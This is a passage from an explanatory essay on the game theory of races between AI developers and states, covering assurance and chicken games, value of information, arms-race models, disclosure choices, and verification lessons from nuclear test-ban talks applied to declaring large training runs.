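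In a game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Developers could be in a similar position if a lone training run brought a large prize but two hurried runs at once were likely to end in disaster. With illustrative values for these outcomes and a credence of 0.60, holding back is worth 64 and going ahead is worth 58. A developer that says "we can't be sure they will stop, so we have to go ahead" is therefore assuming that it isn't in a game of chicken. If it is, the chance that the rival won't stop is a reason to hold back.

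Recent models differ on which of these situations AI developers and states are in. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its opponent's, and work on safety slows the growth of capability. On these assumptions, slowing down reduces a country's security by the same amount whatever its opponent does, so beliefs about the opponent can't affect whether it should slow down. Much of this conclusion follows from the paper's choice to treat defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and loss of control as a later one, which leaves the security formula with no term for a disaster.

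Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, include the disaster. Their preprint considers two states that can pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly all economically relevant fields. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and allow the cost of losing control, which falls on both states, to be larger than that. They find four patterns:

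- When the cost is high enough, both states pause whatever they expect of each other.
- When it is low compared with the fear of losing, both race. This pattern includes the prisoner's dilemma.
- In between, there can be an assurance game, in which each state pauses if it trusts the other to.
- If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up.

In this model, a joint pause is easier to sustain when the winner of a race would gain a smaller advantage. The model can't establish how likely a pause is, because its 15% risk of catastrophe from racing is an assumption based on surveys of researchers who disagree widely. Two of the paper's seven authors are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper does show that states' selfishness alone doesn't make a race inevitable.

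A developer that doesn't know which game it is in can average the values. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance of the assurance game and a 20% chance of the prisoner's dilemma. Going ahead alone is then worth 74 on average instead of 70, and the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.83. If the two games are equally likely, going ahead alone is worth 80, as much as joint restraint, and no credence below 1 would justify holding back.

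### A smaller or later run

Developers usually have more than two options. Suppose this one can also do a smaller run, or delay the full one, and tell others what it is doing. This option is worth 74 if the rival is holding back and 37 if the rival is going ahead. It is never the best choice given what the rival is actually doing, because holding back is better in the first case and going ahead in the second. Like the third floodgate in the miners case, it can still be the best choice for a developer that doesn't know which case it is in.

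The smaller or later run has an expected value of 37 + 37*p*. This is higher than the value of going ahead when *p* is above 3/7 (about 0.43), and higher than the value of holding back when *p* is below 9/11 (about 0.82), so the developer should choose the smaller or later run between those credences. The table compares the three options at the original credence of 0.60 and at the two credences the developer might reach after a search for hidden runs finds nothing.

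| Credence that the rival is holding back | Hold back | Smaller or later run, disclosed | Go ahead | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 52.0 | 59.2 | 58.0 | Smaller or later run |
| 0.75 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 62.5 | Smaller or later run |
| 0.83 | 68.1 | 67.7 | 64.9 | Hold back |

The middle option is most valuable where the other two are tied, at 0.75. The decision at 0.83 is too close to rely on heavily, because the smaller run would be the best choice there too if it were worth 75 instead of 74 when the rival holds back.

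Whether such an option exists depends on the technology. A run at half the planned size may be commercially useless, or just as dangerous as the full one. A delay may leave expensive chips idle. The figures also exclude any effect the disclosure has on the rival. If announcing a smaller run raised the chance that the rival would hold back from 0.60 to 0.65, the option would be worth about 61 instead of 59.2.

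### What better information is worth

The same numbers give a limit on how much the developer should spend on finding out what its rival is doing. Suppose a perfectly reliable source could tell the developer before it chose. There is a 60% chance that the source would report restraint, in which case the developer would hold back and get 80, and a 40% chance that it would report a run, in which case the developer would go ahead and get 40. The average is 64. Without the source, the developer's best option is a compromise worth 59.2, so perfect information is worth 4.8 units. If the developer could only hold back or go ahead, its best option without the source would be worth 58, and perfect information would be worth 6.

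Real searches are worth much less than perfect information. The search described earlier has a 70% chance of finding a hidden run and never raises a false alarm. It finds a run in 28% of cases, and the developer then goes ahead and gets 40. In the other 72%, the developer's credence that there is no hidden run rises to 0.83, and it holds back, with an expected payoff of 68.3. The average is 60.4, so the search is worth 1.2 units, a quarter of the value of perfect information.

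Information has value only if it might change the decision. If a search with a 50% chance of finding a hidden run finds nothing, the credence that no such run exists rises to exactly 0.75. For a developer who can only hold back or go ahead, the two options are then equally good, so the search is worth nothing. If the smaller run is also available, the search is worth 0.6 units because finding a hidden run would lead the developer to do the full run instead. In a prisoner's dilemma, even a perfect informant has no value for this decision.

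These limits don't cover other uses of the information. A government that learned of a hidden run might warn the public, tighten its defences against the resulting model or impose sanctions. It should add the value of those responses before deciding how much to spend.

### Whose losses the values count

The values so far cover only the developer's own gains and losses, including its share of any disaster. A developer can therefore calculate correctly that going ahead serves its own interests and still be wrong to do so, because most of the people at risk from its model are neither its owners nor its customers.

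To include them, suppose each large run does expected harm of *h* to outsiders, in the same units. The harm from the rival's run is the same whatever the developer does, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The developer subtracts *h* from both values for going ahead, and the threshold for preferring restraint becomes (30 − *h*)/40. The threshold falls to 0.60 if *h* is 6 and to 0.50 if *h* is 10. When *h* is above 30, restraint is better even if the rival is certain to go ahead.

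The value of the middle option, the smaller run, also changes. Suppose a full run does harm of 10 and the smaller run does harm of 8. At a credence of 0.60, holding back is still worth 52, but the smaller run is now worth 51.2 and the full run 48. Holding back has moved from last place to first without any new evidence about the rival.

This calculation assumes that a second dangerous run does as much additional harm as the first, but it might do little if the rival's model would already let criminals do everything the developer's model would. The developer should then subtract *h* only from the value of going ahead alone, which makes the threshold 30/(40 + *h*). A harm of 10 lowers the threshold only to 0.60.

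Outsiders can also benefit from a run, for instance if the model speeds up medical research. A net benefit to them of 4 per run raises the threshold to 0.85. So counting outsiders doesn't always favour restraint, but leaving them out makes restraint look less worthwhile than it is when the harm to them is larger than the benefit. A regulator therefore shouldn't base a public duty on a developer's own table. A government makes a similar mistake if it counts only its own citizens when a disaster would cross borders.

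### How small doubts spread

The calculation so far uses a fixed credence of 0.60, but the rival may be making the same calculation about the developer. Suppose the rival has the same four values, no middle option, and its own credence of 0.60 that the developer is holding back. It will go ahead, because 0.60 is below the 0.75 needed for restraint. If the developer learns this, its credence that the rival is holding back should fall almost to zero, and it will go ahead too. This can happen even though both want joint restraint, and without either believing that the other is aggressive.

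Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show that even a tiny chance of meeting an aggressive rival can start this process. In their model, two players simultaneously decide whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, each gets 0. A player who doesn't build while the other does loses *d*. A player who builds alone gains a small advantage, *μ*, but building always has a cost. Each player knows its own cost but not the other's. A player whose cost is less than *μ* will build whatever the other does. Everyone else prefers that nobody build.

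A player who thinks the other will build with probability *q* should build if its own cost is below *qd* + (1 − *q*)*μ*. Suppose building is worth *d* = 100 if the other player builds and *μ* = 2 if it doesn't, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 80. Only the 2.5% of players with costs below 2 want to build whatever the other does. But since each player has a 2.5% chance of facing one of them, all players with costs below 4.45, or 5.6% of the total, should build. Repeating this reasoning raises the share to 9.3%, then 14%, then 20%, until everybody builds by the twelfth step.

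The chain can continue even if aggressive players become rarer. Baliga and Sjöström prove that it always reaches everyone if, for every cost *c*, *d* times the share of players with costs up to *c* is at least *c*. In the example, that product is 1.25*c*, so the condition holds. The condition fails if too few players are in the next group to be drawn in. If almost everyone except the aggressive 2.5% had costs between 40 and 80, for example, hardly anyone else would build in response to a 2.5% risk, and restraint could survive.

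So the danger comes both from the aggressive few and from not knowing how strongly the other side is tempted. Baliga and Sjöström note that the chain can't start if both players know one player's preferences. It may therefore help rival developers if even one of them can make its incentives plain, perhaps by signing contracts under which it would lose money by exceeding the limit.

Talk can also help, even though it is free and non-binding, and every player has reason to sound peaceful so that the other stays unarmed. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each player sends a "dove" or a "hawk" message before choosing whether to build. Players with high building costs send "dove" sincerely. Those with the lowest costs also send it, because they hope to build against an unarmed opponent. Players with fairly low costs send "hawk". They care most about matching what the other does, and two players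 who send "hawk" can recognise each other as willing to stop. If one player sends "hawk" and the other "dove", both build.

These messages break the chain because they identify the players most easily drawn into building. A player who has sent and received "dove" knows that the other is either peaceful or very aggressive, and if very aggressive players are rare enough, restraint is worth the risk. In this equilibrium, the probability of an arms race falls from one to almost zero. But there is always another equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages. Talk also doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma.

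In 1912 Britain proposed to Germany a pause in battleship building, but Germany refused and the race continued. In 1935 Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of Britain's, but Hitler, one of the very aggressive players who send "dove", used the agreement to gain time.

Economists reach a similar result with global games, which Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced in 1993. In these games the players' payoffs are closely related, but each player observes them with a small error. Suppose two developers each commission a study of how dangerous a large run would be. A developer whose study leaves it exactly undecided cannot tell whether its rival's study was slightly more or less alarming, so it has to treat the rival as equally likely to hold back or go ahead. Under certain conditions this reasoning extends to all other cases, and each developer chooses whatever would be best at a credence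 of 0.5 that its rival will hold back.

Economists call that choice risk-dominant. With the original values, holding back is worth 45 at a credence of 0.5 and going ahead is worth 55, so both developers go ahead and each gets 40 instead of 80. Restraint becomes risk-dominant only if its threshold is below 0.5. A rule-maker could lower the threshold by improving the outcome for a developer that holds back alone. If that outcome were worth 35 instead of 10, perhaps because a government had promised to defend the developer against a rival that broke the limit, the threshold would fall to 0.33.

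Neither result means that every doubt will ruin joint restraint. Baliga and Sjöström point out that restraint can survive when each side is nearly certain of the other's values and learning what remains unknown about one would reveal nothing about the other. Both theories also assume the players follow long chains of reasoning about each other's reasoning, which real boards may not do.

### When a rival that is behind will gamble

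A developer's estimate of what its rival will do should also depend on who is ahead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this with two states racing to use a technology that could harm both. Each state's knowledge grows over time, partly by luck. At every stage a state can wait, use a version it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster. A disaster gives each state a utility of −1, winning gives 0, and losing gives −*e*, where *e* is between 0 and 1 and measures how much the states dread each other's victory.

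A simplified calculation shows why the state that is behind might gamble by deploying now. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 20% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster and a 69% chance of losing anyway. When *e* is 0.6, waiting is worth −0.6 and gambling about −0.52, so it should gamble. When *e* is 0.3, waiting is worth −0.3 and gambling about −0.32, so it should wait. If its chance of winning were only 5%, gambling would be the better choice only when *e* was above about 0.69.

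The full model gives the same pattern. When the states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state has little chance of winning, the lagging state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. When the states are very hostile and the lagging state is not far behind, it cuts corners. Catching up then lowers the shared risk, because the state can compete with a version of the technology it understands better. In this model, therefore, a close race is not always the most dangerous kind, contrary to a common assumption.

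Making the technology safer can also raise the overall danger, unless the improvement is large enough to outweigh the extra use that results. In one of the paper's examples, with *e* at 0.3, neither state uses its most powerful version if each use has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If research brings that risk below about 17%, both states use it at every stage.

These results are about deploying a technology, but a developer can apply them to training by asking whether its rival is behind, still has a chance and fears losing. If all three are true, the developer should be less confident that the rival is holding back. The model is less helpful about hidden activity because each state in it always knows how much the other knows, whereas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), rivals' internal capabilities become visible only after a delay.

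Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, looked for similar behaviour in people. They paired 338 online participants, each playing a company. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and whoever was ahead at the end won a prize. But a winner who had played Unsafe risked a setback that would wipe out their earnings. The maximum risk, faced by a winner who had always played Unsafe, was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

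The researchers had predicted that people would play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In further analysis, they found that people were more likely to play Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. For a participant who had played Safe and was level with the opponent, this multiplied the odds by about 1.8.

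The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often after both players had chosen Safe, but the result was only just statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in another. The researchers also warn that these patterns don't establish cause and effect. The experiment also doesn't reproduce the assurance game, in which joint restraint is best for everyone, because two Unsafe players earned more in each round than two Safe ones.

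### Experiments with known and unknown danger lines

Some experiments on climate change come closer to an assurance game. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students at a German university into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each member €0.05, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

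An equal share of 150 chips cost each student €6. Paying that to avoid a €15 loss is well worth it if the others pay too, but achieves very little if nobody else does.

When the students knew the danger line was 150 chips, eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. In the other two, a single member bought far less than pledged. When they knew the line but not the size of the loss, which could be from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. But when the line could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, nine groups were certain to suffer the loss and the tenth had a 93% chance of it. Average purchases fell from 151 chips to 77.

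In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) calculated how much uncertainty the students should be able to tolerate. If the others are doing their part, one more €1 chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the line is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of *R* chips, that chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by 1/*R*. It is worth buying only if 15/*R* is at least 0.95, so *R* can't be above 15.8. With any wider range, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

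| Where the danger line could be | Groups out of ten certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 chips | 8 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the calculation predicted. The results for the known line and the widest range are the same in both papers, so they probably come from the same groups and don't count as a replication.

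*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) offers a more independent test. The researchers gave 240 people in Australia $40 each and had them play a ten-round game in groups of six. A group that contributed less than the danger line lost 90% of its remaining money. When groups knew that the line was $120, 90% of them contributed at least that much. When it could be anywhere from $0 to $240, only 30% did.

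Other groups started with the same uncertainty but received a warning halfway through. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–$156 made little difference. One that narrowed it to $108–$132 raised contributions in the second half, and 70% of groups reached $120, but just 20% contributed the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety. The difference between 70% and 30% was not statistically significant with only ten groups of each kind.

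Uncertainty may be even more harmful when people can't assign probabilities to the possibilities. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, groups did particularly badly when they knew neither the threshold nor how likely each possible value was. It helped when members signaled early that they were willing to contribute.

Developers don't know how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model, and the proposed limits, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, suggest that the uncertainty is very wide. So the fear of crossing a danger line probably won't hold developers back by itself, even if they all agree that the line exists. A law can set a clear line at 10^26 FLOP, but crossing it wouldn't automatically bring a loss, as crossing the known line did in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, where everyone lost €15. The law would need its own penalty, and Barrett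 and Dannenberg suggest trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

### What students can show about companies and states

The participants in these experiments were anonymous, had only small sums at stake and usually played for less than an afternoon. An AI company has shareholders, contracts and a reputation, and its executives may disagree with one another. Governments that take part can also change the rules partway through. An 80% success rate among groups of students is therefore almost no guide to how often developers would keep an agreement.

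Comparisons within an experiment are more useful. The students were much the same whether the danger line was certain or uncertain, so the uncertainty probably caused the difference in their behaviour. If companies face similar incentives, the same uncertainty would probably affect them too. But those who see a prisoner's dilemma and those who see an assurance game disagree about what incentives companies face. The experimenters chose the values themselves, so their results can't settle that disagreement.

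The repeated experiments also gave players information about each other that rival developers rarely have. After every round, participants in the AI race saw their opponent's last choice, risk and progress, and the Australian groups saw what each member had contributed. Neither experiment tested how long people keep holding back when they can't find out whether the others are holding back too.

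## Choosing what to disclose and to whom

Unlike the players in those experiments, developers usually learn what their rivals have done only if the rivals tell them, and each developer must decide how much to disclose in return.

### What to tell and whom to tell

A developer can disclose a training run's existence or size, the model's capabilities, its own precautions, or signs of danger found in testing. It can tell the public, a regulator, an auditor who keeps the details confidential, or the rival. The rival learns anything the public learns, so publishing has all the disadvantages of telling the rival. A developer that first tells only a regulator can still publish later, whereas publishing can't be undone.

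| Disclosure | Main reason for it | Main reason against it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of a run, to a rival | A rival that feared something larger may relax | A rival that suspected nothing may start a run of its own |
| Size of a run, to a regulator | Officials can tell whether a legal duty applies | The figure may leak, and it is a poor guide to what the model can do |
| Size of a run, to an auditor | The auditor can check the records and report only whether the run was under the limit | The rival has to trust the auditor |
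| Capability, to the public | People can prepare for what the model can do | Rivals learn how close they are |
| Capability, to a regulator | The government can strengthen its defences | Officials may want to exploit a lead |
| Precautions, to the public | Outsiders can find weaknesses, and other developers can copy good methods | Details of security help thieves |
| Precautions, to a rival | The rival has less reason to fear a reckless race | The rival may learn how much speed the developer has given up |
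| Warning signs, to a rival | The danger may threaten both | The rival may suspect a trick |
| Warning signs, to the public | Managers find it harder to bury them | Details may help people misuse the model |

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) argues for compulsory transparency, even if only to government officials. In its games, players often stole one another's models or algorithmic secrets, and the victims sometimes discovered only near the end that their work had been wasted. Telling only officials is a sensible compromise for information about capability, but it would give thieves a reason to attack the regulator's files as well.

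### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) argue in *Racing to the Precipice* that rivals may be safer if they know less about each other. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

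A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model has three information conditions.

**No team knows any team's capability, including its own.** All *n* teams choose the same safety level, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. But the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster when the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), with *s* capped at 1.

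Each team knows only its own capability. A strong team expects to win and can be careful, while a weak team takes risks. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1. Since a reckless team is a weak one, it wins only if all the others are weak too.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ with safety level *s*. The second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would be worth about *s* − Δ to the second team. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team, where *e* is enmity. The second team therefore does better by overtaking whenever *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader lowers its safety to Δ/*e*. When enmity is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead has a 70% chance of causing a disaster, and one that is 0.05 ahead has a 95% chance.

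The table uses the paper's formulas to calculate the overall risk of disaster with two teams.

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Total ignorance is always safest in this model, but developers that constantly test their own AI systems can hardly remain ignorant. Their realistic choice is between keeping capabilities private and sharing them (the last two columns). Keeping them private is safer when enmity is high and capability matters a lot. Sharing them can be safer when enmity is lower and cutting corners matters more, as the last row shows.

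The danger of public knowledge in the model comes largely from the assumption that the highest score always wins. If two teams are almost level, a small cut in precautions turns a certain loss into a certain win, so each has a strong reason to take fewer precautions than the other. The model also leaves out agreements between teams, although Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

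### Close rivals and distant ones

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. Their model has two states, and a state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)).

The number *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time when *m* is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 99% when it is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the state with the highest score is certain to win, as in the 2013 model.

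When rival states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart, because the one behind gains little by cutting corners and the one ahead can be careful without much risk of losing its lead. If they are close, both cut safety to get in front. This second effect is weak when luck plays a large part, because giving up precautions only slightly improves a state's chance of winning. Secrecy is then more dangerous than disclosure, since a state that fears it is behind may give up precautions and, with some luck, win with an unsafe technology.

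In the paper's main example, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. A race is already quite decisive when *m* is 6. If two equally capable states raced and one dropped every precaution while the other kept them all, the reckless one would win 99.8% of the time. So public knowledge lowers the total risk in many races, though the threshold would change with different values for enmity and capability.

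Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races are less decisive while a technology is new and more decisive near the end. It isn't clear which stage AI training is in. Developers have found that more compute usually produces better models, but Grok 4's enormous training run did not put it clearly ahead of models trained with less compute.

Two historical cases show how disclosure can spur a race between close rivals. The Soviet Union's public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 led President Eisenhower to give new priority to a delayed American satellite programme, and the United States launched a satellite within four months. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race.

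Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of the missile gap is less convincing. They argue that the United States might not have built so many missiles if the Soviet Union had shared proof of its real strength. But after learning in 1961 that it was far ahead, the United States still expanded its arsenal from about 40 missiles to more than 1,000 by 1965. In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any one model.

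Both models treat the race as a single contest, but openness has another advantage when rivals can respond to each other over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can develop AI at any speed up to a maximum, while safety research advances at a slower, fixed speed. A disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. Each firm may be willing to keep to the safe pace as long as it can see that the other is doing so. If new capabilities stay hidden until deployment, a firm that exceeds the safe pace can build a lead before its rival reacts. For example, if safety research advances at 40% of the maximum speed and the delay is six months, the cheating firm gains a lead equal to 3.6 months of full-speed work. With a one-month delay, the lead is less than three weeks of such work. Prompt disclosure of capability therefore makes a joint slowdown easier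 to sustain, even though it can make an unrestrained race worse.

Publishing capability discoveries goes much further than publishing test scores. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that race through a dangerous period in 18 months, whereas a common rule would stretch it to 69 months. In the model, if every lab published its discoveries at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. But a single lab's restraint doesn't slow the others. The result also depends on an ideal form of openness that would be hard to enforce, and the published discoveries would also reach reckless groups outside the race.

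### Warnings that look like tricks

A rival may doubt a developer's warning about a danger found in testing, even though the developer would seem to have every reason to share it. A false warning could help the developer catch up or pull further ahead while the rival stops to investigate. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) points out that AI labs have spent years warning of extraordinary dangers while their business has grown enormously.

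*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, considers two competing labs, each with a private warning system. Each lab must decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to share its evidence. The first result is a "hysteresis trap", named for the tendency to stay in an existing state after conditions have changed. Each lab fears losing its place in the race, so both require too high a level of risk before they act, and even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action.

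Second, a lab can undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing selectively to make a danger look more severe. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, and a test detects the danger 90% of the time when it exists and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when it doesn't. If the lab announces a single test in advance and it raises an alarm, the rival's estimate should rise to 69%. But if the rival suspects that the lab ran ten independent tests and published only the most alarming result, the same alarm should raise its estimate only to about 28%, because ten tests have a 65% chance of producing at least one false alarm when the danger doesn't exist.

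A developer can make its warning about a dangerous ability more credible by announcing its tests beforehand, publishing all the results, and giving the rival the means to repeat the tests. According to the conference paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence for itself. But the details that would let a rival check a dangerous ability may also help it build a model with that ability. An auditor that both sides trust could run the test instead.

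A believable warning may still change little. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes almost everything, and finds that even a real but limited disaster is unlikely to slow the race by itself. Depending on what developers believe about their rival, a disaster can speed the race up. According to the paper, a disaster would probably help only if it led to measures that change the incentives, such as making developers liable for harm.

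### When silence is informative

If a developer could easily prove that it was being careful, outsiders might reasonably wonder why it hadn't. Suppose an auditor rates developers' precautions from 1 to 5, all five ratings are equally common, and each developer can choose whether to publish its rating. If outsiders assume that a silent developer has an average rating of 3, those with a 4 or 5 will publish. The average among the silent is then 2, so developers with a 3 will publish too. That lowers the average to 1.5, which gives developers with a 2 reason to publish. Only those with a 1 stay silent, so outsiders can infer their rating. Economists call this result unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each derived it separately in 1981.

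The chain works only if outsiders know that the developer has a rating to publish, the developer can't fake it, and publishing it does the developer little harm. Suppose publishing exposes secrets worth as much to the developer as 1.2 rating points. Developers with a 3 then keep quiet, because publishing would leave them with a net 1.8, which is less than the average of 2 among the silent. The silent group then includes both careless and reasonably careful developers.

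Silence can be more revealing when it comes from a rival that usually publishes. In the earlier calculation, a rival's failure to publish its compute lowered the developer's credence that the rival was holding back only from 0.60 to 0.59, because almost nobody publishes such figures. A rival that had always published them might go quiet 10% of the time if it were holding back and 60% if it were going ahead. Its silence should then lower the developer's credence to 0.20. But if the rival had just designed a new chip that it wanted to keep secret, its chances of going quiet might be 50% and 80%, and the credence should fall only to 0.48.

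Inferring that a state has weapons because it resists inspection can be a serious mistake, as it was with Iraq. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections even though it had suspended its programmes by 1996. It planned to restart them once sanctions ended, but it obstructed inspectors because it feared that the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow the regime. American intelligence agencies knew that Iraq had hidden weapons work before and concluded, largely by presumption, that it was doing so again. The obstruction contributed to the war in 2003.

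### Assurance and exposure

Coe and Vaynman use the Iraqi case to support a general explanation of why states so rarely agree to limit arms. In their model, one state could secretly arm and another wants to monitor it. For an agreement to hold, monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement.

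These requirements can conflict. Suppose a developer would gain 30 by breaking a limit undetected and lose 20 if caught. It can expect to lose by cheating only if the chance of detection is above 60%. If raising the chance that high means letting the rival read training logs from which it could copy the developer's methods, the developer will refuse. The two may then reach no agreement, even though both would prefer one to a race.

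If monitoring exposed nothing else of value, an agreement would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat, because the monitored state could open itself up until cheating was no longer worthwhile. Fear of cheating therefore can't explain the lack of agreements unless openness also harms the monitored state. The harm is greater when the restricted activity takes place alongside other secrets. For example, inspectors can check a few large uranium enrichment plants without seeing much else, but verifying a ban on assembling nuclear warheads might take them into many military bases.

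Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections needed for broad arms limits because they would have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreements of the period limited large warships, which states could count through espionage, without inspections. Such cases fit the theory, although they don't prove that exposure was the main obstacle every time. The model also assumes that monitoring never produces a false alarm, but monitoring AI chips probably would, because the same chips can train models or serve customers.

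### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union seemed close to banning all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and President Kennedy asked for seven.

The two sides had earlier been further apart on the number of inspections. In August 1960, according to Time's *world test ban chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three in reply to an American suggestion of 20. It withdrew the offer in November 1961 and accused the West of wanting to send in "NATO spies". Khrushchev renewed it in December 1962, partly because his diplomats believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had said two to four would be enough. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. The U.S. Department of State's *Summary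 of Print Volume VII* records that the meetings had no interpreter.

How much the difference between three and seven inspections mattered depended on how often a country cheated. Suppose there were 40 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random. If one tremor was a secret test, inspectors would catch it 8% of the time with three inspections and 18% of the time with seven. If ten were secret tests, inspectors would catch at least one 59% of the time with three inspections and 89% of the time with seven. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors.

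Both governments tried to reduce the problem. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), President Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable safeguard against inspectors spying on their way to a site. That April, he and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested a quota covering several years, which inspectors could use more flexibly than an annual one. Their joint letter, in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), shows that they also disagreed with Khrushchev about what to settle first. He wanted to fix the number of inspections before discussing procedures, while they thought they couldn't agree on a number until they knew what inspectors would be allowed to do.

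On 15 July, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. The treaty signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground tests, which would have needed inspectors. Rivals can make the same bargain over AI by limiting large data centres, which they can already see from outside, rather than the training runs inside them.

### Advance notice of a training run

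An August 2026 analysis in War on the Rocks applies the lessons of the test-ban dispute to a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set size and allow the other to monitor it. Undeclared runs above that size would be illegal. The agreement would provide warning while allowing both countries to continue developing AI without a cap on what they built.

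An agreement between rivals to warn each other about large training runs makes sense when neither side expects a small lead to last and both want to avoid a panicked response to a surprise. A leader that expects its advantage to become permanent has little reason to join, because a warning would give the other side time to react. Refusing to join would be evidence of that expectation only if outsiders could rule out that the leader refused for fear of exposing other secrets.

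Monitors might need to see how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. From this they could also learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. One proposal is therefore to separate evidence of compliance from other information and let the inspected side check what the monitors collected and kept. Cryptographic methods might let chips confirm how much computation they have done without revealing the training process, but nobody has established that such a system would be secure against a hostile state.

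Even limited reports can reveal more than intended. A series of reported totals may show how often a lab runs experiments, and someone who combined them with satellite images, power use and job advertisements could estimate when its next model was due. Better AI tools help monitors catch forbidden runs, but also help them extract secrets from permitted ones, including from reports collected years earlier. A developer deciding what to disclose therefore has to consider what a rival could work out from the information, both now and later.

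### Knowledge in return for restraint

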